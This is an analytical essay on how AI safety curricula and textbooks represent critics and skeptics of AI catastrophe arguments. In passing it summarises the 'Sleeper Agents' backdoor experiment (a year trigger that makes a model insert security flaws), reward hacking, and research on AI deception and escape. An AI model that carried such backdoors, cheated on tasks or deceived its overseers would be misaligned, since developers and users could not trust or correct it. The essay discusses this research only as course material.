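The many disagreements in Ngo's further readings don't necessarily show that the course is well balanced, because the people disagreeing may hold similar views. In week 3, Christiano disputes Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden intelligence explosion and says that progress will speed up continuously. Yudkowsky then explains why he thinks humanity is likely to lose, and Christiano replies. Ngo's note points out that their views are closer than they look, because Christiano also expects self-improving AI to cause incredibly rapid growth eventually.

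The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to being an outsider. He thinks an intelligence explosion is less plausible than a new phase of growth in which the whole economy doubles every few weeks. Ngo says this differs significantly from Yudkowsky's position but supports the broader claim that technology will speed up far more than almost anyone expects. That is a fair reading of Hanson's paper, so a student could read every item in the debate without encountering anyone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

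Week 1 includes a piece by Lohn and Musser on how much longer computing power can drive AI progress, which is at least a question skeptics raise. In week 2, Ngo recommends only the timelines and incentives sections of Carlsmith's report. That leaves out the section where Carlsmith gives each step of the argument a probability, which is the most useful part for a student who doubts one of the steps.

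Some of the omissions were avoidable. Ngo could not have included Narayanan and Kapoor's essay or Pope's, which did not exist yet. But Grace's counterarguments came out in 2022, when "Stochastic Parrots" and the longer version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* were already a year old. Any of them would have fitted into the first three weeks. The dispute over what "safety" means concerns the technical track at least as much as the course's separate governance track, where Ngo might say the present-harms critics belong.

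### Questions that come with answers

The exercises show what students have to do with the ideas. One in week 1 is about the "no free lunch" theorems, which are mathematical results about learning and search. Suppose a program has to guess the answers to three yes-or-no questions it has never seen. There are eight possible sets of answers, and if all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing gets an average of 1.5 right. The theorems show that, more generally, no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Some people conclude that the idea of general intelligence makes no sense.

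Ngo mentions this objection and answers it in the next sentence: general intelligence only has to mean doing well on problems that are plausible in a universe like ours. In the exercise, students then give three ways in which those problems are more restricted than all possible problems. Ngo's answer is correct, since real problems have regularities that a system can learn. But students practice only defending the course's side, against an objection that appears in none of the core readings and that the stronger opponents don't need.

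The exercise would be fairer if students had to consider how someone who accepts Ngo's answer might still argue against the prospect of AGI. They might say, for example, that a system could do well on a huge range of problems and still be bad at some that bring power, such as winning people's trust over many years.

The last discussion prompt in week 1 is much better because it treats whether we will build transformative AGI as an open question. It asks for the most plausible ways in which the hypothesis that "we will eventually build AGIs which have transformative impacts on the world" could be false, and how likely they are. Ngo also suggests that students consider what evidence would change their expectations about timing in either direction.

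However, students don't have to think about the prompts before the meeting, and they have nothing to read on this one. Newcomers to the subject will have to invent the skeptical case in a few minutes, and they will probably invent a weak one. The prompt also covers only capability and impact. Someone could be certain that transformative AGI is coming and still think, as Pope does, that it will probably be safe.

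Other exercises lead students toward the opponents' best arguments without mentioning them. In the exercise on companies, students consider which of the mechanisms that restrain companies would also restrain AI systems that seek influence, which leads fairly directly to Barnett and colleagues' argument about Microsoft. One suggested project is to review the literature on an important belief and set out the strongest arguments, so a determined student could spend ten hours on Grace's arguments.

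The curriculum therefore fails the question about presence for all four groups of opponents, at least in its core readings. It gets partial credit for assessment because of the prompt and the project. On the no-free-lunch objection, the course gives only its own view and includes no reply from opponents.

### The MIT reading group in 2026

Ngo's curriculum is no longer current, so it makes sense to repeat the count on a course that is. MIT AI Alignment is a student group whose more than 300 active members describe themselves as working to reduce risks from advanced AI. Its introductory course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), has eight weekly meetings and assigns no work outside them. In term time, about ten students meet with two facilitators over dinner. With so little time, they are unlikely to give much attention to anything outside the core readings.

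None of the 22 core readings in Weeks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 of MIT AI Alignment's course presents an opponent's case. Weeks 2 and 3, on how training can produce bad behavior, have four readings each. Week 4, on threat models, has five, Week 5, on supervising and controlling AI systems, has four, and Week 7, on governance and liability, has five.

The list differs from Ngo's mainly in its evidence. Ngo had to rely heavily on arguments about future systems, while the MIT students read about experiments on real language models. In "Sleeper Agents", researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The result is important, but an optimist would answer that the researchers put the behavior there deliberately, so the experiment shows that such behavior is hard to remove,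 not that ordinary training produces it.

So the absence of optimists matters more in 2026 than it did in 2022. They argue about this kind of evidence, and students who read six or seven experiments in two weeks need to know that people draw different conclusions from them. The MIT list includes some experiments in which training led to bad behavior without being designed to, such as Anthropic's work on reward hacking, where a model learns to cheat on its tasks. A good discussion would compare these with experiments in which the training was designed to produce bad behavior.

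Week 4 has a similar gap. One core item is "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", a video based on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, and the scenario itself is on the recommended list. Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear on the week's core, recommended or further lists. The learning objectives require students to explain two ideas and why they are central to concerns about advanced AI: the orthogonality thesis (a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal) and instrumental convergence (almost any goal makes survival and resources useful). None of the week's objectives covers objections to either idea.

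The further readings are broader. They include work on AI and democracy, and a paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh on how smaller harms could accumulate into an existential catastrophe, which might interest a present-harms critic. They also include a 2024 RAND study, which found that the language models of the time made no significant difference to the quality of plans for biological attacks. In 2024, that was good evidence for doubting the misuse premise. Models have improved so much since then that a student reading the study now would need a warning about its date.

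The normal-technology view would fit most naturally in *Week 1* of MIT AI Alignment's course, and a verdict on the whole course would have to include that week's core readings. The week's objectives include understanding the main arguments for "acceleration vs. slowdown". The further readings include the old debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky and a study in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. Like the RAND study, the programmer study is useful to a skeptic but describes tools that are now far out of date.

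Supporters' texts can become outdated too. Week 3's further readings include a talk, also on Ngo's list, about Turner's theorem that optimal agents tend to seek power. The talk fairly represented Turner's views in 2022, but he has since criticized such theorems, and a student who finds it on a 2026 list can't tell this from the list. Adding Turner's later essay beside the talk would fix this and give the week an opposing view.

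MIT AI Alignment already teaches one dispute well. Its *Week 6* covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and ends with a counterpoint from Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher. He argues that these methods will never reliably catch a deceptive AI and should be one defense among several. Students then have to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability. The opposing view gets a fair hearing because an expert holds it, it comes last, and students have to argue it. This dispute is within the field, since both sides think deceptive AI is worth worrying about, but asking students for the strongest case on each side would work just as well for the question of whether people will lose control of AI. That question is the most obvious of the "hard, open questions" that MIT AI Alignment wants applicants to be willing to engage with.

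### What happens in the room

A reading list records what someone planned to teach. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, describes facilitating a later version of the course that grew out of Ngo's curriculum, and the notes include plenty of material that wasn't on the official list. Reynolds says that Kai-Fu Lee and other leaders in AI seem skeptical that AI will transform the world this century, which is more than the 2022 core readings offered. But Reynolds only mentions this skepticism before recommending an essay by Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as the best reply.

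The notes on governance also link to "Why AI Will Save the World", a 2023 essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen attacks fears about AI. A rater who looked only at the official list could miss it. But the essay may never have come up, because Reynolds preferred governance for week 7 and the group chose the alternative topic, agent foundations. Facilitators also differ, so the same list could produce a lively argument in one group and quick agreement in another. Complaints from participants can show some of what happened in the discussions, though they come from the people who felt strongly enough to write.

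Assigning the right text doesn't guarantee that students will understand it either. *CAIAC Papers Week 8* (2025), a participant's notes on a student fellowship at Columbia, shows that the group read "AI as Normal Technology" in its final week. Columbia did well on the first three questions. But according to the notes, the essay's core thesis is that progress might be slow and that fundamental barriers may keep AI well below AGI for decades. The essay's argument doesn't depend on slow progress in AI methods. This is only one reader's summary, but a facilitator could have caught the mistake by asking the group what would follow if progress sped up.

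To find out how a class treats opposing views, someone has to sit in on a few meetings or, more easily, ask students to write a paragraph defending one of those views. If Narayanan would recognize his own position in most of the paragraphs, the course has given it a fair hearing, whatever is on the reading list.

Raters can also disagree about the list itself. One might count Hanson as an opponent because he rejects the intelligence explosion, while another leaves him out because he expects the economy to double every few weeks. Simple percentages hide disagreements like this when nearly every reading is on the same side. Suppose one rater marks only Sutton's essay as opposing among Ngo's 32 core readings, and another marks only the reading on debate. They agree on 30 of the 32, or 94 percent, yet they don't agree on a single opposing reading. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement,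 corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.9375 − 0.9395) / (1 − 0.9395) ≈ −0.03

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these two raters agreed slightly less than that. They should classify the readings separately, discuss any they disagree about, and publish the full list with a reason for each decision. Someone who thinks Hanson belongs with the opponents can then reclassify him and count again.

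## What the textbooks say about their opponents

Ngo's curriculum and the MIT course consist mostly of other people's writing, so a rater can count the readings by author. Textbooks are harder to rate because one team explains everybody's views in its own words. The rater has to find where each opponent appears, judge the description, and check whether the references would lead a reader to the opponent's own work.

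The two main textbooks date from about the same time. Hendrycks's book is dated 2025, but its references list no web page accessed after June 2024. The *AI Safety Atlas* is a website that can be revised, and its chapter on risks is dated 20 November 2024. Neither could have included Narayanan and Kapoor's essay of April 2025, but both could have included "Stochastic Parrots", Grace's counterarguments, Pope's essay and Barnett's argument about specifying human values.

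### Present harms, left to others

Hendrycks says in the introduction that many of the harms AI does now, such as misinformation, lost privacy and damage to the environment, are "already well-addressed by others", so he concentrates on large and sometimes irreversible threats from advanced systems. For the harms he leaves out, he cites Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* and a 2021 paper on language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues.

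Telling readers about a gap is better than hiding it, but "well-addressed" is ambiguous. Other writers have described these harms well, but a hurried student could easily conclude that the harms have also been dealt with, which doesn't follow. Crawford's book, whose subtitle refers to the "power, politics, and the planetary costs" of AI, also argues that the industry depends on minerals, cheap labor and other people's data. A reader who sees the book cited only for topics covered elsewhere won't learn that it makes an argument about power.

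Hendrycks doesn't strictly follow this division. Chapter 1 discusses AI-generated disinformation and warns that a small group could use surveillance and censorship to make its power permanent. Later chapters cover bias and inequality. Dobbe and colleagues also worry about concentrated power, but they are criticizing companies that already have it.

### Accelerationists as a threat

Section 1.2.2, in the part of chapter 1 on malicious use, is about people who might deliberately release dangerous AI agents. It opens with ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody built on GPT-4 in 2023 and told to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but it couldn't plan well enough to do harm. Hendrycks then considers who might release a more capable agent, and names accelerationism as an ideology that could pose a "unique threat". He defines accelerationists as people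 who want AI to develop as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it, and he thinks this sentiment is common among leading researchers and technology executives.

Hendrycks gives three examples. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, regards AI systems as humanity's rightful heirs and has called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control of them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent AI scientist, says that humans won't remain the crown of creation and that this is fine. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", thinks AI will inevitably succeed us and that "we should not resist succession". In the next paragraph, Hendrycks turns to people who might release AI to cause harm, starting with sociopaths and psychopaths, who make up about 3 percent of the population.

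These are alarming things for influential people to say, and it is reasonable to ask what someone who welcomes humanity's replacement might do. But Hendrycks's definition of an accelerationist also includes a person who wants faster development because they expect it to cure diseases, and who would be horrified by "succession". None of the three quotations expresses that person's view or gives a reason for opposing regulation. Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay does give reasons, but it isn't among the references. Students who read this section learn to see accelerationists as dangerous without learning how they would argue against regulation.

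Sutton's words come from his own tweet and a recorded talk, Schmidhuber's from a documentary, and Page's from a book by a prominent opponent, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Hendrycks is friendlier to some of these ideas elsewhere. Chapter 2 presents "The Bitter Lesson" as an important insight into why larger systems succeed, and the references for chapter 3 include an essay by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who wants to speed up technologies that protect people.

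### Skeptics without names

Section 2.5 deals with how soon AI might match an average person at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks begins by calling it "comfortable" to believe that this is a long way off, so he attributes a motive to skeptics before presenting their arguments. He then answers two objections to the idea that such AI is possible. The first is that silicon can't do what brain cells do, which he compares to vitalism, the abandoned theory that living things contain a special ingredient that other matter lacks. The second is that copying a brain would be enormously difficult, and he replies that airplanes fly without flapping their wings.

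The airplane reply is a good one, because several of the skeptics Trötzmüller interviewed did think researchers would have to understand the brain first. The comparison with vitalism is less fair, since someone could doubt silicon for ordinary physical reasons, such as how much energy it needs. Grace, Narayanan and Kapoor don't raise either objection. The only other skeptics in the section are an unnamed group who expected the benefits of larger models to run out quickly, and Hendrycks reports that events have proved them wrong.

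He then gives three obstacles that he takes seriously:

- Researchers may need new concepts, and nobody can predict when those will arrive.
- Developers may run out of good training data. They might buy private data, generate their own, or let systems improve by competing against themselves, as the game-playing program AlphaGo did.
- Investors may lose interest if the costs of better models rise faster than the income from them.

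This part is fair. Hendrycks also notes that leading scientists in the 1950s and 1960s expected far too much too soon, and concludes that the timing is highly uncertain. None of the three obstacles has stopped progress since 2024, so a teacher should present them as the state of the debate in that year.

He uses a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI experts as evidence on timing. Their combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2059. Katja Grace, the first author of the 2023 survey, had already publicly objected to the argument that powerful AI would be catastrophic, but he does not include those objections.

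The section ends with a warning that AI can be dangerous long before it reaches human level, because a system that is very good in one area could do great harm. That is true, but it also means that a skeptic who is right about timing has done little to show that AI is safe. The section doesn't include a reply from any skeptic.

### Slow adoption, in the chapter on governance

The book's best skeptical material comes about 340 pages later, in section 8.2 on economic growth. Hendrycks first gives the case for explosive growth. If AI systems can do research, they can produce better AI systems, which then do more research, and some studies suggest that the world economy could grow more than ten times as fast as it does now.

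He follows this with a long list of reasons for doubt. Land and energy are limited, and researchers may already have made the easy discoveries. Regulators may insist on human doctors and lawyers, and people may prefer human teachers and athletes, just as they still watch human chess players. Tasks that AI can't do may also hold back everything else. To use invented numbers, if a product takes 100 hours of work and AI makes 80 of those hours instant, the other 20 remain, so the same workers can make at most five times as much.

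Hendrycks also describes an effect named after the economist William Baumol. When technology makes workers in one industry more productive, their wages rise. Other industries then have to pay more to keep their staff, even if those workers are no more productive than before. Services that are hard to automate, such as nursing, therefore take up a growing share of spending and slow overall economic growth.

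Hendrycks also lists slow adoption, using the example of electricity and citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. He leaves the question of explosive growth open. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument, including the electricity example, also appears in the book. An older web copy of the book's *Acknowledgements* page lists "Timelines" as section 8.2, so the material on growth may have been added during revision.

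However, Hendrycks applies slow adoption only to growth. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it also affects safety, because AI does harm mainly when people deploy it. Hendrycks teaches many of the methods they recommend, including least privilege, fail-safes and layers of defense in chapter 4 and resilience in chapter 8. A student could finish the book knowing how these measures work and why AI may spread slowly, without learning that some experts conclude from both that people will probably keep control.

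### Fairness as a topic

Section 6.3, on fairness, is about 11 pages long. Its main example is COMPAS, software that over 100 American jurisdictions have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants as riskier than white defendants with nearly identical records. The software's makers answered that its scores were accurate for each level of risk. Hendrycks explains that the two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and that no tool can satisfy both under normal conditions.

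An example with invented numbers shows why. Of 100 defendants in group A, 50 will reoffend, and of 100 in group B, 20 will. A tool labels each person high or low risk, and in both groups 60 percent of high-risk people and 10 percent of low-risk people reoffend. To match those totals, the tool has to label 80 people in group A as high risk and only 20 in group B. Among people who would not reoffend, it wrongly labels 32 of 50 in group A (64 percent) and 8 of 80 in group B (10 percent) as high risk. The tool's makers can therefore say that its labels are equally reliable for both groups, and ProPublica can say that people in group A who would not reoffend are wrongly labeled far more often. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes.

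This teaches the dispute well because it presents both sides as reasonable and shows students exactly where they disagree. Hendrycks also admits that technical repairs aren't enough. He recommends independent audits and involving the people a system affects, and he says that legal and social reform can achieve more than technical fixes, although it usually costs more. His position is closer to that of Dobbe and colleagues than most technical treatments of bias are.

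But the section omits the fairness researchers' case against the book's priorities. It includes no one who thinks that extinction receives too much attention, that talk of it helps AI companies, or that courts should not use a tool like COMPAS at all. In Hendrycks's example of involving the people affected, a hospital plans to introduce an AI notetaking assistant, and nurses, doctors and patients suggest improvements. Dobbe and colleagues would also want those people to be able to reject the assistant. Gebru, who objects to doctors using Whisper for patient notes, might well reject it.

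### Critics in the references

The book has 466 numbered references, and many of the critics are there for other work.

| Person | What Hendrycks cites | Their argument about AI risk, which he leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Arvind Narayanan | A textbook on fairness in machine learning | AI is a normal technology (published later) |
| Yann LeCun | Research on neural networks | AI does not threaten humanity's existence |
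| Margaret Mitchell | A method for reducing bias | The pause letter served the interests of its backers |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert, co-author of *Hard Choices* | A paper on designing rewards | The people affected should help decide what "safe" means |
| Steven Pinker | A history of violence | People can decline to build a dangerous superintelligence |
| Katja Grace | The survey of AI experts | The usual argument for catastrophe has gaps |

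Bender and Melanie Mitchell don't appear at all. Gebru isn't named either, although she co-wrote a paper on auditing that is cited with "et al." Searching for names can therefore mislead, since it misses Gebru and finds Pinker in a passage that has nothing to do with his opinion of AI.

J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), one of the book's references for chapter 3, does challenge part of the argument for catastrophe. It examines the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Gallow finds some of the tendencies that Bostrom predicted but not others, and concludes that they give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe. A teacher could assign the paper as a dissenting text alongside the book's pages on power-seeking.

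The empirical optimists have closer ties to Hendrycks's book than its arguments suggest. Hendrycks thanks Matthew Barnett for a major contribution to the governance chapter, and the recommended reading for that chapter includes a review of explosive growth by Erdil and Besiroglu. The three later wrote "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" together. Barak recommends the book in its opening pages "even if you disagree" with some of it. Hendrycks could have asked one of them to write a page on why alignment might be easier than he fears.

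### The *AI Safety Atlas*

The *Atlas* opens with a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who sees no path that guarantees safety and thinks it might be sensible to stop developing AI further. Grey and colleagues introduce him as a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Hinton shared that award with Bengio and LeCun, so it is as good a reason to listen to LeCun as to Hinton. Quoting both would have shown students on the opening page that the field's founders disagree.

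None of the nine chapters is about critics. The overview introduces each chapter with a question, and some of these questions assume a disputed answer. The question for the specification chapter, for instance, is why it is so hard to tell AI systems what we want. Barnett had already argued in 2023, citing GPT-4 as evidence, that this was no longer so hard. Grey and colleagues could ask how hard it is instead, which would leave room for Barnett's view without changing their own answer.

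The introduction to the *Risks* chapter has a similar problem. Grey and Segerie (2024) ask why increasing capabilities are a problem and answer that more capable models bring larger potential risks. This restates the claim, although the rest of the chapter describes the dangers in detail. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the step from capability to danger, because they think people can prevent capability from turning into power.

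Grey and Segerie divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks arise when AI interacts with politics, markets and the rest of society, in situations where "no single entity is liable". Some harms fit this description. But "Stochastic Parrots" traces AI's harms to particular companies and the people who run them, which raises the question of who decided that nobody was liable. A class could take a harm that the chapter calls systemic and look for the people who could have prevented it.

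An earlier draft of the strategies chapter, *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, says more about the optimists. It warns that some classic arguments for AI risk may be flawed, citing Turner's change of mind and the criticism of the counting argument, and directs readers to Turner's own essay. This is the clearest acknowledgment of the optimists in either textbook. The overview's summary of the finished chapter mentions only strategies, so teachers who assign that chapter should check whether it still includes the warning, and add Turner's essay if it doesn't.

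### Both books, question by question

The table applies the seven questions for judging a course to both books. The answers for the *Atlas* are based only on the overview, the introduction to the risks chapter and the draft on strategies. Objections may well come up in the other chapters, so these answers may not hold for the whole textbook.

| Question | Hendrycks | *AI Safety Atlas* |
|---|---|---|
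| Is the view present? | Skeptics and slow adoption, yes. Present harms as a topic only. Optimists, one reference at most | Optimists, in the draft. No chapter on any opponents |
| Core or optional? | In the main text, but in widely separated chapters | In the main text of the draft |
| First-hand? | Mostly summaries, though Sutton's own words appear | The draft cites Turner |
| Strongest version? | Yes on economic growth. No on accelerationism or the critics' case about priorities | Turner is a strong choice. The other groups have no equivalent |
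| Who has the last word? | Left open on timing and growth, otherwise Hendrycks | The overview opens with Hinton's warning and closes with an invitation to join the field |
| Do students have to argue it? | The printed chapters have no exercises. The website has quizzes and discussion questions | Exercises and discussion guides exist. None of the aims in the overview requires it |
| Up to date? | Mid-2024 | Risks chapter, November 2024 |

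Hendrycks's textbook does better than Ngo's core readings at including opponents, mainly because of sections 2.5 and 8.2. It does worst with the optimists, who dispute a premise that much of chapter 3 depends on.

Students on the course that goes with his book can fill some of the gaps, because they choose their own projects. The course website, AISES, lists honorable mentions for a project on the "stochastic parrot" debate about whether AI systems reason and for one called "What if we just…didn't build AGI?" These mentions suggest that the organizers reward students who raise awkward questions, though students have to know about a debate before they can choose to write about it.

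### Whether a textbook may choose its scope

Hendrycks can reply that every textbook has limits. A book on earthquake engineering doesn't need a chapter on road accidents, even though road accidents kill people every day. Readers interested in AI's environmental damage can read Crawford, and a book that covered everything would cover most of it badly. The Center for AI Safety was also fairly open about the course's purpose when it launched it, promising to explain why many experts are concerned about severe risks to society, but not why others aren't.

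Grey and colleagues wrote the *Atlas* because newcomers were each spending hours working out the same ideas before they could contribute. For someone who has already decided to work on AI safety, a clear account of deceptive alignment is probably more useful than another argument about whether the field should exist.

These are good reasons for leaving out subjects. They are much weaker reasons for leaving out objections to what the books do say. The earthquake book can ignore road accidents, but it has to tell engineers how likely an earthquake is, and if seismologists disagree about that, it should mention the disagreement. Hendrycks teaches a tool that makes the same point. The classic risk equation in chapter 4 adds up, for every possible hazard:

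risk = probability of the hazard × severity of the harm

Hendrycks concentrates in chapter 1 on what could go wrong. He says that some of his scenarios are more likely than others, but he doesn't put numbers on them. This is a sensible way to begin a safety review, since it stops people from overlooking a danger, but it works poorly for deciding how much the danger matters. A skeptic can accept everything he says about severity and still think a catastrophe is 100 times less likely, which makes the risk 100 times smaller, and this approach gives the skeptic no place to express that disagreement.

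The defense therefore works best against the present-harms critics, since many of the harms they describe are a separate subject. Even so, the decision to devote a book to catastrophe reflects a judgment about priority that these critics dispute. Hendrycks gives his reasons in two sentences. He could have added a third saying that some researchers think the choice is wrong and naming one of them. On one slide of his Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos summarizes the disagreement as alignment researchers asking whether AI will kill us and fairness researchers asking whether it is discriminating. The slide also gives the two groups' different timescales.

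The defense hardly works for skeptics and optimists, who dispute probabilities and mechanisms that the textbooks themselves discuss. How publishers and authors describe the books also matters. Barak calls Hendrycks's textbook the most comprehensive exposition of "the case" that AI raises catastrophic risks, and a book that makes a case can reasonably leave the other side to others. But the publisher presents it as a comprehensive guide for courses in AI ethics, AI policy and the effects of AI on society, as well as in safety. The *Atlas* also now reaches people who haven't already made up their minds. Grey and colleagues report that the École Normale Supérieure in France and the University of British Columbia are using it in formal courses for computer science students, many of whom may never read another text on the subject.

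A teacher who likes either book can supplement it with a few readings. Narayanan and Kapoor go well with section 8.2 of Hendrycks, because students will already know the economics and can focus on the argument about control. Pope's passage on ice cream or Gallow's paper would suit chapter 3, and Turner's essay would suit the *Atlas* chapter on generalization. *Hard Choices* goes with the section on fairness, where students could return to COMPAS and decide who should have been able to stop a court from using it.

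## How university courses bring in opposing views

A teacher who adds an opposing text to a course must also decide when students read it, what they do with it and who answers their questions. University teachers have tried several arrangements since 2023, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

### Two forecasts in the first week

Boaz Barak taught Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course on AI safety. For the first meeting he assigned "AI as Normal Technology" together with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research. Students also read METR's study of the software tasks AI can finish, and they commented on the readings online before class.

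This arrangement does well on the most important criteria for judging a course. The course assigns Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of the normal-technology view as core reading, before it teaches students anything else.

Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students in the class, published notes on the discussion, which included some objections to *AI 2027* and the answers to them. One objection was that the scenario contains too many specific details that look subjective. The answer was that the scenario is one path someone might reach by starting from reasonable beliefs and repeatedly asking what would happen next, rather than a conventional forecast.

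Another objection was that it makes no sense to say an AI system "wants" something if it only predicts the next word. The notes answer that people also say companies and nations "want" things, and that what a system does matters more than whether it really has goals.

The next objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor might have raised, was that the timeline in *AI 2027* is too short because new technology takes time to spread. Wang answered that the danger in the scenario comes from competition and from the use of AI in a few places, possibly only inside the laboratories, so it doesn't depend on public adoption.

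The last objection was that chip export controls should be at the top of the list of things to do if a race between the United States and China causes so much of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that the controls were probably good, but that the United States would waste even a two-year lead. He said it would probably let China steal the models, and would speed ahead when it could have used the time to pause.

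The notes contain no comparable answer from Narayanan or Kapoor. They do include the *AI 2027* authors' main criticism of the essay, that AI can improve itself and electricity couldn't, but nobody replies to it or to Wang. Narayanan or Kapoor could have replied to Wang that a system used only inside a laboratory still has to turn its capability into power, and asked which of the laboratory's controls were supposed to have failed, but few students could come up with that in their first week.

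The imbalance may have been smaller in the discussion itself, since three people chose what to include in the notes from a long meeting. The class also examined the normal-technology essay on its own terms. Students wondered whether a model's written reasoning makes its advice easier to check. A doctor could use the reasoning to confirm a diagnosis, but a convincing series of flawed steps might lead the doctor to check less. Students expected AI to advise people in medicine and defense, and thought the savings in time and money could push organizations to hand over more important decisions. This seriously challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that businesses have good reasons to keep AI under control.

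Barak's lecture also gave the skeptics some support. He distinguished between AI that could do most remote jobs and AI that had replaced people in half of them, and warned that there could be a long gap between the two. The first mass-produced electric car appeared in 1996, and it took another 20 years for many people to drive one.

Pairing two readings can also suggest that there are only two positions. The two readings here offered slow change or superintelligence within a few years, and neither makes the case of the present-harms critics or the empirical optimists. Barak is close to the optimists, so students heard that view from their teacher. But the course website's resources for the session on scheming include Carlsmith's report and nothing by Turner, Pope or Belrose, who dispute the argument that training tends to produce schemers. For the session on AI that improves itself, the site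 lists 13 items and marks four as reading for class. The essay "The Case Against the Singularity" is listed but is not one of the four.

### Whom to invite

Kokotajlo's answer shows how much it helps, when presenting a view, to have someone available who holds it. Barak had an unusual difficulty in choosing speakers because he also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. The course website describes this as a potential conflict of interest and lists whom students can contact if it bothers them. Barak also writes there that he would consider the course a success if its graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

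About three weeks into the course, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that he was trying to find diverse speakers but that people from OpenAI were easier to get. He also knew some of OpenAI's work especially well, such as its model spec, which describes how its models should behave. He wasn't yet sure how well he was handling the conflict.

A reader, Aaron Scher, was surprised, because other AI safety programs had found speakers from across the field and emails to strangers often worked. Barak replied by listing seven confirmed speakers from outside OpenAI: three from Anthropic and one each from Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. He explained that people at OpenAI accepted his invitations more often and that he knew who there would suit the course. He also wanted each lecture to build on the earlier ones, which a visitor's standard talk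 wouldn't do.

The schedule on the course website names ten guests. Eight worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the other two came from Redwood and Apollo, which study how AI systems might deceive their developers or escape their control. The seven from outside OpenAI differ from its staff mainly in who employs them. None of the guests came from fairness research, and neither Narayanan nor Kapoor is on the schedule.

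A teacher who wants guests to disagree could start with the disputed claims and look for someone who rejects each one. The guests needn't attend in person. Two of Barak's early guests spoke by video, and he found that the class stayed interactive because the students were all in one room. Twenty minutes with Kapoor by video would have given the normal-technology view a guest advocate, as the opposing view had in Kokotajlo.

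People who are more worried than Barak can feel left out too. When Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, described the course in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, one reader objected in the comments to the course's closeness to OpenAI. OpenAI says it wants to develop AI capable of improving itself, which this reader considers extremely dangerous. The reader feared that courses like this one dismiss such worries and concentrate on short-term harms that could embarrass the companies. Another commenter thought the connection was acceptable if the teacher told students that many reasonable people find the companies' behavior highly irresponsible. The Harvard course did spend a whole session on self-improving AI, but a guest who thinks the companies should stop would have been as useful as one who thinks they are harmless.

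### What the Harvard students thought

Harvard (2025) asked the 65 students to evaluate the course, and 44 responded. Of the 35 who gave an overall rating, 28 chose "excellent" or "very good".

One student complained that the course took the industry's current work on AI safety "as gospel", although much of that work was speculative. The student wanted the whole class to argue about it and to question the guests harder. Almost every meeting went on YouTube, which the student thought was a good way to keep discussions from becoming controversial. A commenter who may be the same student wrote that Barak often mentioned critics of AI's effect on the climate, with whom he partly disagrees, but that the class never discussed the subject.

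Most students did not share the complaint about the atmosphere. Of the 31 who answered, 29 agreed that their classmates listened with an open mind, and 27 of 29 felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. However, students can feel free to speak even when nobody in the room represents the opposing side. Rinberg sent out a separate questionnaire and used ChatGPT to summarize the 21 responses. According to the summary, students had a "reasonably strong desire" for more time to question guests and more encouragement to challenge contested claims. Only a few minded the recordings. Both samples are small and may include the same students, but more than one student evidently wanted more argument.

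Harvard also asked students whether the course had changed their views of AI. One now considered AI safety the world's most important problem. Another took misalignment more seriously but still expected AI to be a normal technology in the immediate future, with harm coming mostly from lost jobs, scams and cyberattacks. A student, who had never expected AI to rise up and kill everyone soon, was glad to find that Barak had a similar view. Of 32 students, 18 said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much".

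According to Rinberg, 274 people filled in a form to say they were interested. The staff selected students by their interest, their background and their score on a first assignment, in which they repeated an experiment on how training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general. Selecting by interest produces a lively seminar, but it probably excludes many people who think the subject is overblown and who would have raised opposing views without prompting from the staff. At least one student who wasn't very frightened of AI was admitted, and recommended the course for its variety of perspectives.

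### Graded debates at Princeton

Harvard's students wanted more debate. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, which Peter Henderson taught in spring 2025, debate counted for 35 percent of the grade. The course held two debates a week, each about one or two research papers, and every student had to take part in two debates over the semester.

A typical panel had one presenter, two critics and two proponents. The presenter summarized the paper in at most eight minutes. The proponents then argued for it as if they were conference reviewers who wanted it accepted, and the critics argued against it. The proponents answered the critics, the two sides debated, and then the whole class joined in. Each audience member scored the paper from 1 to 10 before and after the debate, and the staff shared both sets of scores.

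In Princeton's course, critics who called a paper's experiments unconvincing had to say which experiments were missing. This is a particularly good rule because it makes both skeptics and supporters of the catastrophe claim say what evidence would be convincing.

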